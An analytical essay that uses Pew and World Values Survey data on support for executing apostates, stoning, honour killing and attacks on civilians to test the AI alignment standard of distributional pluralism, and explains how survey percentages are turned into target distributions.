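# Survey Support for Killing as a Test of Distributional Pluralism

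## What distributional pluralism requires and why questions about killing test it

An AI language model meets the standard of distributional pluralism when it gives each possible answer to a question as often as a specified group of people does. For example, in November and December 2011, interviewers for the Pew Research Center asked 1,798 Egyptian Muslims whether they favoured or opposed "the death penalty for people who leave the Muslim religion". In the full results of Pew's *The World's Muslims* (2013), 88% favoured it, 10% opposed it and about 1% did not know or refused to answer. (The main text gives 86%, which is the share among only those Egyptian Muslims who also want sharia as the law of the land.) A model built to match Egyptian Muslims should therefore favour the death penalty in about 88 of every 100 tries when asked the same question.

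Many readers will see that as a reason to reject the standard, and they may be right. But the researchers who proposed it anticipated a version of this problem, and a pollster looking for a substitute for a survey sample would want exactly this output.

The term comes from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a conference paper that sorts out what people might mean when they ask for AI systems that serve many values at once. A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a reference population G, on their definition, if for a given prompt x it is as likely to provide response y as G is. They give this in words. As an equation it reads:

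P_model(y|x) = P_G(y|x)

Here x is the query given to the model, y is one possible response, and G is the reference population, the people whose answers the model has to match. The left side is the probability that the model gives y when it receives x, and the right side is the share of G that gives y. The same query can produce different answers on different runs because a language model samples its words from a probability distribution.

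The equation is strict because it has to hold for every response. On the Egyptian question, a model that always answered "favour" would fail because it would give that answer 12 points more often than the respondents did. A model that always refused to answer would also fail, as would one that always replied "88% of Egyptian Muslims favour it", because that reply describes the respondents and none of them gave it as an answer.

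Some researchers, including Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, write the equation with an "approximately equal" sign. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) do the same in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of the research, and point out that the human side of the equation is itself an estimate. They also insist that anyone who claims a match must declare the reference population. The Egyptian case shows why, because only 18% of Tunisian Muslims favoured the penalty in the same Pew survey, and no single distribution of answers can match both countries. A model can also match a whole population without matching the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give an invented example in which two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a model reverses them. The overall share choosing A is one half in both cases, but the model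 is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group.

### The other two kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues define two more standards, and Wu and Bodhwani illustrate all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window (the range of ideas a public finds acceptable at a given time), requires a model to present every reasonable answer, however many people hold it. Here the answers are to expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep access as it is. Steerable pluralism requires a model to answer faithfully from a specified perspective, such as one that prioritizes access for people with limited mobility. Distributional pluralism requires a model to give each answer as often as people hold it. If 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model should give those answers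 at those rates.

The death penalty for apostasy (leaving a religion) shows the differences between the three kinds of pluralism more clearly than car-free streets do. Before an Overton-pluralistic model can answer, somebody has to decide whether execution is a reasonable answer. It might qualify, because Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it, though they add that top-down restrictions such as safety may apply. A steerable model would defend the penalty when a user asked for that perspective, but Sorensen and colleagues say developers may want to rule out some perspectives, such as hate speech. The definition of distributional pluralism includes no step for deciding which answers are acceptable, so a model that meets it can endorse the penalty without a user asking for that perspective.

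### Why anyone would want a model to match

Sorensen and colleagues offer five reasons for pluralism in general:

- Developers will customise models for people with different values, and they need to know which values a user can choose among and how well a model follows the choice.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method that rewards a model for answers people prefer, fits the model to an average preference. It treats disagreement between people as noise when the disagreement is information.
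- A general-purpose model has many kinds of user and many uses, so it needs testing against many of them.
- Many modern societies value the acceptance of competing views for its own sake, and the authors cite Tocqueville, Berlin and Rawls among the theorists who have defended it.
- Human diversity is worth reflecting. Exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation, and unfairness grows when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

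These reasons support pluralism more than they support matching. Deliberation benefits when a person sees several views side by side, which Overton pluralism provides, whereas someone who asks a matching model a question once gets one view, drawn at random. Customisation requires steering. The more convincing case for matching is that researchers use models to simulate populations, pilot surveys and study the internet as a cultural artefact. A model that is more uniform or more liberal than the people it stands for gives them wrong results. For example, a simulated sample of Egyptian Muslims that unanimously opposed the death penalty for apostasy would understate support for it by 88 points. Sorensen and colleagues also recommend that researchers compare whole distributions when they ask which group a model resembles, and they report experiments suggesting that standard alignment training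 moves models away from human distributions.

They name the standard's "proportional nature" as a limitation, because a model will output frequent opinions more frequently, "even if this response is harmful". They suggest that a window of reasonable answers, as in Overton pluralism, might reduce the problem. They also ask whose distribution a general product such as ChatGPT should match, and leave the question open. For many open-ended queries, it is also unclear to them whether anyone has data on how often people give each response. They say the standard may help in the study of culture but may be a poor fit for customer support, where a company needs tight control over what the model tells people.

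Later papers make the same point more strongly. Bao and colleagues call distributional pluralism a descriptive approach, useful for social simulations, and warn that copying a population's statistics in normative contexts may amplify its existing biases. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, draw on sociology to argue that structural inequalities often shape the opinions people report, so a model that copies those opinions may copy the exclusions behind them. They hold that pluralistic systems still need explicit safety and rights-based limits on which perspectives they may surface or act on.

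So it would be unfair to present the Egyptian result as something these authors overlooked. None of them argues that a public assistant should match every population on every question. But their concession doesn't specify how serious or how common the harmful views might be. "Harmful" could describe a rude opinion that 3% of people hold, which a developer might reasonably tolerate for the sake of an accurate model, but an 88% chance of endorsing an execution is a different kind of harm.

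### The test as an argument

Set out in steps, with the part of the test that examines each one, the argument runs as follows.

1. A model meets distributional pluralism for a population only if it gives each answer as often as that population gives it. This is true by definition, but applying it takes decisions, such as whom to count and what to do with people who gave no answer. Building the target distribution, the list of shares that the model has to match, is where those decisions fall.
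2. Some populations endorse killing at measurable rates. Choosing the survey questions supplies the evidence. Checking the measurements then asks whether people who tell an interviewer that they favour a killing do in fact support it.
3. Therefore a model that meets the standard for such a population endorses killing at the same rate. Working out what a matching model would say and do examines this step, since picking "favour" from a list is some distance from giving advice or taking an action. Measuring real models shows how near any existing system comes.
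4. A model should not endorse killing at that rate. Deciding what to do with the endorsing answers takes up this premise.
5. Therefore the standard is wrong, or it is incomplete, or it suits some other use. The choice among these depends on how one handles the endorsing answers, and the conclusion weighs them.

If a model matches the distribution of opinion in a population, and some of that population endorses killing, it follows almost by arithmetic that the model will sometimes endorse killing too. Most of the dispute is over whether the polls measure support for killing and whether a model should express such support.

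That second claim is a moral one, and polling cannot establish it. Most of the Egyptian Muslims in Pew's sample might well reject it in the case of apostates. Anyone who asserts it has already accepted that some answers are wrong however many people give them, and a pluralist can fairly ask who decides which answers those are. This is a real drawback of the argument. Most people would probably accept it in the case of apostasy, but they might hesitate over a killing they find easier to excuse.

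The claim also depends on what the model is for. If a demographer draws a thousand simulated answers and 880 of them favour the death penalty for apostasy, each answer is a data point and not advice to anyone. If an Egyptian who has left Islam asks a chatbot the same question, he would read the same answer as a judgement that he should die. Someone who finds this difference important can accept every step of the argument and conclude only that models should match a population's answers in simulation but not in advice. Someone who wants matching in advice as well has to add a limit to the standard and say what it excludes. The remaining option is to deny that matching a population was ever a proper aim.

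The problem is treating a population's opinion as the target, which is not a reason for developers to go back to a single answer per question. On this question, a model that always gave the most common answer among Egyptian Muslims would favour execution every time, while a model that matched the distribution of their answers would favour it less often.

Questions about killing suit the test because a large share of survey respondents can support killing, while few developers would be willing to ship a model that expressed that support. A question about car-free streets would reveal nothing, because a model that sides with a 20% minority one time in five does no harm. On taxes or immigration, a reader who disliked the output would often just be disagreeing with the opinion. Rare and ugly opinions raise the same problem as killing in principle, but a defender of distributional pluralism can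 dismiss a 1% answer as a sampling oddity and cannot dismiss a majority that way.

### How a survey estimates what a population thinks

The "measurable rates" are estimates from samples. Pew's Egyptian sample covered 24 of the 29 governorates and left out five frontier provinces that held 2% of the population. Pew's contractors divided the country by region and by urban and rural areas, then drew districts at random, with larger districts more likely to be chosen. Interviewers followed random routes along streets, skipping households in a fixed pattern. Within each household they chose an adult at random, using either a selection grid or the most recent birthday. These steps are meant to prevent anyone, including respondents, from choosing who is interviewed.

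Weighting corrects for adults' unequal chances of being selected for an interview. If the interviewer calls at their household, an adult who lives alone is certain to be selected, while an adult in a household of four adults has a one in four chance, so the analyst gives more weight to the answer from the larger household. Where appropriate, Pew Research Center also adjusted the weights so that the sample resembled official figures for characteristics such as sex, age and education.

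A different random draw would have produced a slightly different percentage, and the margin of error describes by how much. For a share p in a sample of n people, the usual formula at 95% confidence is:

margin = 1.96 × √(d × p(1 − p) / n)

The term d is the design effect, which accounts for the precision a survey loses by weighting responses and interviewing people in clusters, since neighbours tend to resemble one another. Pew gives a design effect of 2.6 for Egypt, so its 1,798 interviews there carry about as much information as interviews with 690 people picked at random. The formula gives Pew's published margin of 3.7 percentage points when p is one half, where the margin is widest, and about 2.4 points when p is 88%. If Pew repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the samples would fall within that distance of the true share.

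Sampling error therefore cannot explain the Egyptian majority. In an earlier poll, 84% of Egyptian Muslims also said they would favour making the penalty law, according to Pew Research Center's *Stoning Adulterers*. But the margin of error covers only the error from interviewing a sample instead of everyone. It does not cover errors from misleading questions or from respondents who tell an unfamiliar interviewer whatever seems safest. Pew cautions that question wording can affect the findings. In some countries it dropped questions after trial interviews suggested that they might offend respondents or put interviewers at risk.

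## Choosing the questions: what people were asked about killing and what they said

A survey question is useful for this test only if a researcher can put it to a model in the same words and compare the answers. The wording has to specify the act, the victim and the circumstances, because people who approve of one killing often condemn another. The question also needs fixed answer options so that a researcher can count the responses. The pollster must have asked a defined sample, so that it is clear whose views the percentages describe. The published results must show the share of people who chose each answer, not just an average, because a model would have to reproduce those shares to match the respondents.

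Among the Egyptian Muslims whom Pew Research Center interviewed in late 2011, approval of killing ranged from 3% to 88%, depending on which killing the question described. In the same interviews, 88% supported executing apostates and 80% favoured stoning adulterers. Smaller shares thought other killings were often or sometimes justified: 38% for relatives killing a woman for sex outside marriage, 29% for attacks on civilians in defence of Islam, and 12% for relatives killing a man for sex outside marriage. Only 3% called euthanasia morally acceptable.

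Read literally, a question about killing could be about euthanasia for an incurably sick person or the execution of murderers, but both make poor tests. Supporters of euthanasia can say that it serves the person who dies, and supporters of executing murderers can say that the murderer killed first. Many people would therefore see a model that sometimes took either side as reflecting an ordinary moral dispute. The questions that follow are about killing people who have attacked nobody, such as someone who has changed religion, an adulterer or a civilian in a market.

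An endorsing answer here means "favour" on questions that ask whether people favour or oppose something. On questions that ask whether something is "often", "sometimes", "rarely" or "never" justified, it means "often" or "sometimes", the same cutoff Pew uses in its charts. That cutoff is debatable, and moving it would change the results considerably for some questions.

### Execution for leaving Islam and stoning for adultery

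Pew's interviewers read out a list of policies and asked people whether they favoured or opposed each one. The list included the death penalty for apostasy and "stoning people who commit adultery".

Pew Research Center analysed support for executing people who leave Islam among Muslims who wanted sharia, traditional Islamic law, as the official law of their country. At least half favoured the penalty in six of the 20 countries where Pew had enough of these respondents to analyse: Egypt (86%), Jordan (82%), Afghanistan (79%), Pakistan (76%), the Palestinian territories (66%) and Malaysia (62%). Support was 18% in Indonesia and 4% in Kazakhstan.

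These percentages cover only Muslims who wanted sharia as official law, and the size of that group varies widely by country. In Afghanistan it was 99% of Muslims, so the Afghan figure describes practically everyone in the sample. In Kazakhstan it was 10%, or about 100 of the 998 Muslims interviewed, so the 4% reported there represents about four people. A model meant to match all the Muslims of a country would need the percentages for all Muslims, which Pew also published (1% in Kazakhstan, for instance).

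The apostasy question meets most of the test's requirements for a question about killing. It specifies the act (execution), the victim (a person who has left Islam) and two possible answers, but it gives few details of the circumstances. The wording doesn't specify whether the convert gets a trial or a chance to return to the faith, or whether he left quietly or denounced Islam in public. A respondent who would execute only converts who denounce Islam in public still has to choose between "favour" and "oppose". In Malaysia, 19% of all Muslims chose neither, giving no opinion or refusing to answer, while 58% favoured the penalty and 23% opposed it.

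In the respondents' defence, the question is about a law, and a believer may favour a law because he takes it to be part of his religion. Pew notes that certain hadith, reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did, state or imply that the penalty for apostasy is death. Whether someone who gives that answer wants a particular convert executed is a separate measurement problem. It doesn't disqualify the question, because a model that wrote "I favour the death penalty for people who leave Islam" would be endorsing the penalty whatever the respondents had in mind.

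In most countries, stoning for adultery drew more support than execution for apostasy. Among supporters of sharia, 89% favoured stoning in Pakistan, 85% in Afghanistan, 84% in the Palestinian territories and 81% in Egypt, and at least half did in 10 of the 20 countries. The difference is largest where support for executing apostates is low. In Indonesia 48% of sharia's supporters favoured stoning and 18% favoured executing apostates, and in Kazakhstan the figures were 31% and 4%. In Egypt and Jordan, executing apostates had more support than stoning. The stoning question also doesn't state that the person dies. Most respondents probably infer it, but an item that says "the death penalty" is more explicit and so a better choice for a test that uses only one item.

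Pew asked Muslims both questions in 15 sub-Saharan African countries in 2008 and 2009, and in Niger in December 2011. Among all Muslims in those 16 countries, support for executing apostates ranged from 19% in Cameroon to 62% in Djibouti, the only country where a majority favoured it. In Niger, 70% favoured stoning and 32% favoured executing apostates. So the pattern in Indonesia and Kazakhstan also appears where religious punishments have more support.

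### Killings by relatives

The questions on honour killing are better specified, at least in most countries, because they state who kills, who dies, what the victim did and what the killing is meant to achieve. Pew's interviewers told respondents that some people think "if a woman engages in premarital sex or adultery" her family is justified in ending her life to protect its honour. They then asked whether respondents personally felt the practice was often, sometimes, rarely or never justified. A matching question had a man as the victim, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the victim's sex.

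The victim's sex made a very large difference in Jordan, where 81% of Muslims said that killing an accused man was never justified and 34% said the same of an accused woman. Forty-one percent said that killing the woman was often or sometimes justified, compared with 5% for the man. In Indonesia, the share answering "never" was 82% for both the man and the woman.

Pew reports that majorities in only two countries, Afghanistan and Iraq, endorsed the killing of women, with 60% in each. The executive summary describes these as killings of women accused of premarital sex or adultery. But the notes to the full results show that interviewers in Afghanistan, Iraq and Uzbekistan instead asked about a woman who "brings dishonor to her family", with no mention of sex. Pew explains that interviewers in some countries, including Afghanistan and Uzbekistan, had warned that questions about sexual behaviour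 were too sensitive to ask.

The change of wording makes the 60% figures harder to use, because dishonour is a broader charge than adultery. It might bring to mind an elopement or a refused marriage, and respondents had to decide for themselves what the offence was. In the 20 countries where interviewers used the original wording, support for killing the woman peaked at 41%, in Jordan, Lebanon and Pakistan. The wording cannot fully explain the difference, because Uzbek Muslims were also asked about dishonour and only 12% of them endorsed killing the woman. (More of them, 28%, endorsed killing the man, which is the reverse of the Jordanian pattern.) Still, these data don't show whether a majority of Iraqis in 2011 would have endorsed killing a woman for adultery. A researcher who wants a model to match Afghan or Iraqi opinion should ask it the dishonour question, since that is the one people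 answered.

The choice of cut-off also matters. Among Egyptian Muslims, 41% said killing the man was "never" justified and 31% said the same of killing the woman, a 10-point gap that suggests a moderate bias against women. The gap in endorsing answers is 26 points, with 38% for killing the woman and 12% for killing the man. The two gaps differ because 45% said killing the man was "rarely" justified, which falls into neither category. A table with only one of these comparisons would give a misleading picture of Egypt.

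Pew Research Center also points out that the Quran and hadith do not condone honour killing, and it found that in most countries people who prayed several times a day were just as likely as others to reject it. Support for sharia was a better predictor in some places. In Tunisia, 44% of those who wanted sharia as official law said that killing an accused woman was never justified, compared with 74% of those who opposed it. Developers would often be wrong if they assumed that devout respondents endorse these killings and less observant ones do not, so they would do better to take the distribution from the data.

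### Attacks on civilians

For political violence, Pew asked about "suicide bombing and other forms of violence against civilian targets" carried out to defend Islam from its enemies. Respondents again chose among often, sometimes, rarely and never justified. This item drew the least support of all the killing items in the report and produced no majority anywhere. The highest shares of endorsing answers came from the Palestinian territories (40%), Afghanistan (39%), Egypt (29%) and Bangladesh (26%). The share was 7% in Indonesia, 2% in Kazakhstan and 1% in Azerbaijan. Pew also asked the question in Lebanon but lost the results to an administrative error.

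"Rarely justified" is hard to interpret. Pew counts it with "never" when it reports that most Muslims reject such attacks, which is fair if "rarely" is a polite way of saying no. Taken literally, though, it means that bombing civilians is justified in some cases. In Egypt 28% gave that answer. Together with the 29%, they make a majority of 57% who did not rule the attacks out, the same total as in Afghanistan. Neither reading is obviously wrong. A matching model would have to answer "rarely" as often as people did, so its target is the same under either reading. But the reading affects how observers describe the model, and they could use the same numbers to alarm people or to reassure them.

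Answers to the same question show that support for one kind of killing poorly predicts support for another. In Pakistan, three-quarters of Muslims favoured executing apostates, but 13% endorsed attacks on civilians. In Iraq, 60% endorsed killing a woman who dishonours her family, but 7% endorsed attacks on civilians. Pew Research Center found no consistent link between wanting sharia and endorsing these attacks. Supporters of sharia were significantly more likely to endorse them in three of the 15 countries with large enough samples (Egypt, Kosovo and Tunisia) and significantly less likely in Bangladesh.

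The table below shows the share of endorsing answers in ten places. The first two columns cover only Muslims who wanted sharia as official law, and the other three cover all Muslims in the sample. All interviews took place between late October 2011 and early January 2012.

| Place | Execute apostates (% of sharia supporters) | Stone adulterers (% of sharia supporters) | Relatives kill a woman (% of all Muslims) | Relatives kill a man (% of all Muslims) | Attack civilians to defend Islam (% of all Muslims) |
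|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 86 | 81 | 38 | 12 | 29 |
| Jordan | 82 | 67 | 41 | 5 | 15 |
| Afghanistan | 79 | 85 | 60* | 59* | 39 |
| Pakistan | 76 | 89 | 41 | 34 | 13 |
| Palestinian territories | 66 | 84 | 37 | 33 | 40 |
| Iraq | 42 | 58 | 60* | 38* | 7 |
| Tunisia | 29 | 44 | 28 | 21 | 12 |
| Indonesia | 18 | 48 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Turkey | 17 | 29 | 18 | 16 | 15 |
| Kazakhstan | 4 | 31 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

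*Interviewers asked about a person who "brings dishonor" to the family. The data come from Pew Research Center. The figures for killings by relatives are sums of Pew's rounded shares for "often" and "sometimes", so they may be off by a percentage point.

Margins of error for the full Muslim samples in these ten places range from 3.3 points in Tunisia to 6.3 in the Palestinian territories, and they are wider for the first two columns, which are based on fewer people. The Pakistani sample represents only 82% of the country's adults, because Pew's contractors avoided the Federally Administered Tribal Areas and other places they considered insecure. Men are over-represented in the Afghan sample because custom often kept interviewers from reaching women. These problems are too small to explain the difference between Egypt and Kazakhstan, but the order of neighbouring rows is not very reliable.

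### Questions put to the general public

All the figures so far are for Muslims. The World Values Survey (2024), a research programme that has polled national populations since 1981, asks respondents of all religions a question loosely related to killing. They rate terrorism "as a political, ideological or religious mean" on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable).

In the United States in 2017, 2,104 of the 2,596 people in the data file (81%) chose 1. Another 170 chose 2, which looks more like hesitation over an absolute rule than approval. A small cluster of 91 people chose 5, near the middle of the scale, while 24 chose 10 and 26 gave no answer. These counts are not weighted to represent the American population, so the 81% may be off by a percentage point or so as a national estimate.

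With ten possible answers, the cut-off for endorsement is even more arbitrary. If every answer above 1 counts, 18% of the American respondents endorsed terrorism. The figure falls to about 4% if only answers of 6 or higher count, the upper half of the scale, and to about 1% if only a 10 counts. The cut-off at 6 is the most defensible of the three, because a person who picks 2 out of 10 is closer to condemning terrorism than to approving of it, but a newspaper could report the 18% figure without getting any count wrong.

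A more serious problem with the wording is that "terrorism" is already a word of condemnation. People who approve of a bombing tend to call it resistance or retaliation, so they can truthfully tell an interviewer that terrorism is never justifiable. Pew's question describes the act and a motive that the respondent may share, without using the word "terrorism". Other things equal, I expect that wording to bring out more approval.

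In an American comparison, the choice of cut-off determines which group looks more tolerant of violence. In 2011 Pew asked Muslims in the United States its question about attacks on civilians, and 81% answered "never", the same share as chose 1 among Americans in general six years later. If every other substantive answer counts as tolerance of violence, the general public looks more tolerant, at 18% against 13% of American Muslims. If only the stronger answers count, the order reverses, because 8% of American Muslims said "often" or "sometimes" while about 4% of the general public chose 6 or higher. The two questions differ in wording, scale and year, so neither comparison proves anything about the two groups, though either would look like a finding if presented alone.

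For other countries, the most accessible version of the terrorism item is Our World in Data's chart of average scores, *Is terrorism justifiable as a political, ideological, or religious mean?*. Averages are good enough for ranking countries, but a model meant to match the distribution of answers needs the individual answers. The American answers average about 1.56. The average would be the same if 6% of Americans chose 10 and everyone else chose 1, but fewer than 1% chose 10. A model built from the average alone could therefore endorse terrorism without reservation more than six times as often as Americans do and still match their average.

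Our World in Data's chart labels the scores 2022 because that is the last year of the survey's seventh wave. Interviews for that wave began in 2017, so American answers from 2017 appear under 2022. A July 2026 copy of the page still used that wave.

An older item from the same programme fails nearly every requirement. VoxDash's *Using violence to pursue political goals is never justified*, a page on a site that collects survey results, gives answers from the third wave, labelled 1998. Pooled across countries, 52% strongly agreed with the statement in the title, 28% agreed, 12% disagreed and 8% strongly disagreed. The 20% who disagreed may have had very different acts in mind, because "violence" could mean a thrown stone or a massacre, and "political goals" could mean bringing down a dictator or expelling a minority. Some may have disagreed by mistake, since respondents had to express approval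 by disagreeing with a "never", which is easy to get wrong in a long interview. The pooled sample also depends on which countries took part and how many people each one interviewed, so the 20% can't be read as a share of the world's population, and it is hard to say whose opinion a model would be matching. The item does suggest that willingness to excuse some political violence is not confined to one religion.

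### Who gets asked, and when

For the best-specified killing items in this collection, Pew Research Center reports answers from Muslims only, although it also interviewed other people. Its national samples outside Thailand did not screen out non-Muslims. In Russia, it interviewed a national sample of 1,810 people and another 894 Muslims. Only 1,050 of these 2,704 respondents were Muslim, which leaves more than 1,600 of other faiths or none.

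Pew set out to describe the beliefs of Muslims, so questions about sharia and the defence of Islam belonged in its study. It would be odd to ask Russian Orthodox Christians whether people who leave Islam should die. The selection becomes a problem only when someone uses the results for another purpose, as in this test.

The test still works with borrowed questions, because it needs only one population that endorses killing. But this selection of questions cannot support a comparison between religions. The apostasy figures would be a poor basis for one because they vary so widely even among Muslims, from 1% of all Muslims in Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan to 88% in Egypt. These surveys contain no equivalent figures for Christians, Hindus or atheists, which does not mean that support among those groups is zero.

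Developers could easily make that mistake. Suppose a company built target distributions from whatever polls it could find. Its model would endorse executions when simulating Egyptian Muslims but would give no comparable answers when simulating Russian Christians, because the company had no such data for them. The choice of questionnaire would lead users to see a model that associates one religion with killing. It would be fairer to ask everybody questions of the same form, such as whether violence against civilians is ever justified to defend their own religion or country. That wording would be less precise, since "own country" means something different in each place, but it would give every population the same chance to endorse a killing.

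The data also leave out some Muslims. Pew covered 39 countries and territories but could not poll in China, India, Saudi Arabia or Syria because of political sensitivities or security concerns. These missing countries include some of the largest Muslim populations in the world, and the reasons for their absence are probably connected with what people there would feel free to say. Pew also did not ask every question everywhere. The published results on apostasy omit Morocco and Uzbekistan, and the question about attacks on civilians has no results from sub-Saharan Africa. The combined results from the available countries therefore should not be called "Muslim opinion".

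The other limitation is that the data are old. All the figures in the table come from the 2011–2012 round, and the American answers on terrorism date from 2017. Pew's report gives two readings for only one of the killing questions, which asked American Muslims about attacks on civilians. Their answers barely changed. The share saying "never" was 78% in 2007 and 81% in 2011, while "often" stayed at 1% and "sometimes" at 7%. Among Egyptian Muslims, support for the death penalty for apostasy was 84% in the earlier poll and 88% in the later one. Two readings a few years apart are some evidence that these opinions were not short-lived, but they don't show whether opinions have changed in the decade and a half since.

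Egypt shows why that gap matters. Pew interviewed people there in 2011, a year of political upheaval, during parliamentary elections that an Islamist party went on to win. Opinion on religious law may or may not have been typical in those weeks. Even if opinion has been stable since, Pew interviewed only adults aged 18 and over, so no Egyptian who was under 32 in October 2026 could have been in the sample. A model that matched the 88% would match Egyptian Muslim adults of 2011, and the survey could not support a developer's claim that it matches Egyptian Muslims today.

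## Turning survey percentages into a target distribution

A researcher can copy the target distribution for Egyptian Muslims' views on the death penalty for apostasy from the tables at the back of Pew's report, which show 88% in favour. People who quote the survey often use other numbers. Some have mistaken the 86% in the main text for the opinion of all Egyptians, and others have converted it into 64%, which is even further from the figure in the tables.

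### Percentages of part of a sample

The 86% is a conditional percentage, a share calculated only among respondents who gave a certain answer to another question. Pew asked Egyptian Muslims whether they favoured making sharia the official law of the country, and 74% did. Of that 74%, 86% also favoured the death penalty for apostasy. Multiplying the two gives the share who gave both answers:

0.74 × 0.86 = 0.64

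Support for the penalty among all Egyptian Muslims therefore cannot be lower than 64%. It can be higher, because some of the other 26% may favour the penalty too. The full sum has a second term for them:

P(favour) = P(sharia) × P(favour | sharia) + P(no sharia) × P(favour | no sharia)

The vertical bar means "among", and "no sharia" covers everyone who did not favour sharia as official law, including people with no opinion. If nobody in that group favours the penalty, the second term is zero and the total is 64%, so the product is a floor. If everyone in the group favours it, the total is 90%.

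The width of that range depends on how many people the conditional percentage leaves out. In Afghanistan, where 99% wanted sharia, the total must be 78% or 79%. In Kazakhstan, where 10% wanted sharia and 4% of those favoured the penalty, the total could be anywhere from 0.4% to about 90%.

Pew also published the answers of all Muslims, so there is no need to rely on the floor. The table compares the floor with those answers for six countries.

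| Country | Favour sharia as official law (%) | Favour death for apostasy, among those (%) | Floor for all Muslims (%) | Answer of all Muslims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 74 | 86 | 64 | 88 |
| Afghanistan | 99 | 79 | 78 | 79 |
| Pakistan | 84 | 76 | 64 | 75 |
| Jordan | 71 | 82 | 58 | 83 |
| Malaysia | 86 | 62 | 53 | 58 |
| Indonesia | 72 | 18 | 13 | 16 |

The survey data come from Pew Research Center, and the floors are products of its rounded figures.

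In Egypt and Jordan the floor is about 25 points too low, and support among all Muslims is slightly higher than among those who wanted sharia. So the Egyptians who did not want sharia as official law must have favoured the penalty even more often than those who did. Fred (2015), in *A Fact-Check of Bill Maher and His Critics*, confirmed this from Pew's data file. Fred is a pseudonymous blogger, but Pew has released the file, so anyone can check his tables. He found that 63.80% of Egyptian Muslims favoured both sharia and the penalty, while 88.46% favoured the penalty. The difference of 24.66 points comes from the 26% of the sample who did not favour sharia, so about 95% of them favoured execution. Less than 1% of Egyptian Muslims opposed both.

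That looks odd, but Fred suggests on his blog (Empethop, 2016) that some respondents may want parts of sharia without wanting all of it to become law, which would partly explain the result. The cross-tabulation cannot show whether he is right, but it does show that researchers should not guess the missing group's views. The assumption that people who don't want sharia would reject the penalty would be nearly right in Indonesia, where about one in ten of them favoured it, and badly wrong in Egypt.

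In October 2014 the broadcaster Thom Hartmann told his guest, the religion writer Reza Aslan, that Pew had found support for the death penalty for apostasy among "86% of Egyptians". Pew's figure covered only Egyptian Muslims who wanted sharia. Aslan replied that the real number was 64%. Among all Egyptian Muslims the figure was 88%, so Hartmann's number was 2 points too low and Aslan's was 24 points too low.

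Fred traced the 64% to a May 2013 Washington Post article by Max Fisher. The original text survives in WWRN's repost, *64 percent of Muslims in Egypt and Pakistan support the death penalty*. Fisher wrote that Pew had not published figures for all Muslims, so he multiplied the two shares and presented the product as the total. But the figures were on page 219 of Pew's complete report. The Post corrected its Egyptian number in late October 2014, after Fred wrote to the paper, but the corrected article gave a new wrong figure for Pakistan, 62% instead of 75%.

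The same article contains the reverse mistake. Fisher reported that more than 75% of Egyptians supported religious freedom. Pew found that 31% of Egyptian Muslims thought non-Muslims in their country were very free to practise their faith, and that 77% of that group called this a good thing. Pew counted people as supporters of religious freedom for others only if they gave both answers, so the correct figure is the product of the two shares, 24%. Such a product measures the share of people who gave both answers, and is only a minimum for the share who gave the second answer regardless of their first.

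The 86% is still the correct target for a model meant to match Egyptian Muslims who want sharia as official law. That group is a good reference population if the researcher has declared it.

### Muslims, or everybody

The 88% covers only Muslims, but a company that sells a chatbot in a country serves people of every religion there. The difference is modest in Egypt, where Muslims made up 1,798 of Pew's 2,000 respondents, or 90%. This means 79% of all Egyptian adults favoured the penalty even if no non-Muslim did. iMediaEthics' *Do Egyptians Want Freedom of Religion?* made the same assumption about non-Muslims to compare a Pew poll with a Gallup poll that reported on the whole population.

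In Malaysia, the choice of population to match determines whether there is a majority. Among Malaysian Muslims, 58% favoured the penalty. Muslims made up 1,244 of the 1,983 people Pew interviewed there, or 63%, so Muslims who favoured the penalty were about 36% of everyone interviewed. A model built to match Malaysian Muslims would endorse execution more than half the time, while one built to match all Malaysian adults might do so about a third of the time.

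Like the 64%, the 36% is a minimum, but the people left out this time are non-Muslims rather than people who did not want sharia. Pew's interviewers asked the question only of Muslims, according to the questionnaire instructions that Empethop reproduces, so the survey has no information on the other 37% of Malaysians. More than a third of that group would have to favour executing apostates for there to be a majority in the whole country. That seems unlikely, but a researcher who rules it out should state that as an assumption.

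A census count of adults by religion would be a better multiplier than a sample's religious make-up, since some groups may be harder to reach or less willing to talk. The difference would hardly matter for Malaysia, where any Muslim share between 60% and 65% puts the floor between 35% and 38%. The sample's make-up doesn't work for Russia, because Pew interviewed extra Muslims on top of its national sample, bringing them to 39% of the people interviewed. Without those extra interviews, 156 of 1,810 respondents were Muslim, or about 9%. Since 12% of Russian Muslims favoured the penalty, the floor for all Russian adults is 1%, whereas the uncorrected sample would give 5%.

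The choice between Muslims and everybody also matters morally, because the question is about what should happen to people who have left Islam, and a survey of Muslims excludes them. If a developer declares "Egyptian Muslims" as the reference population, the people whom the penalty would kill have no weight in the target. Adding them would barely change the percentage, because few people in Egypt would admit to an interviewer that they had left Islam, but their exclusion is still worth stating in a test of whether a model should endorse their execution.

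### Adding countries together

A developer who wants one target for several countries has to decide how much weight to give each. With equal weights, average support for the penalty among Muslims in the table's six countries is 67%. Weighting each country by its number of Muslim adults, using Empethop's estimates for 2010, lowers the average to 50%. Indonesia accounts for most of the difference, because it has 142 million of the six countries' 316 million Muslim adults and only 16% of Indonesian Muslims favoured the penalty. With equal weights, Jordan's 83% counts as much as Indonesia's 16%, although Jordan has only 3 million Muslim adults. A researcher who simply merged the six data files would get 64%, because each country would then count in proportion to the number of interviews Pew did there.

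Equal weighting can also lower the figure. Empethop combined Pew survey results from 36 countries and found that 39% of Muslim adults there favoured the penalty when countries were weighted by population. With equal weights, the average is 32%, because populous Pakistan, Egypt and Bangladesh then count no more than Kosovo or Liberia.

Distributional pluralism concerns shares of people, so a target that pools countries has to weight each one by its population. An average that counts every country equally describes a typical country and doesn't match the spread of opinion in any actual group of people.

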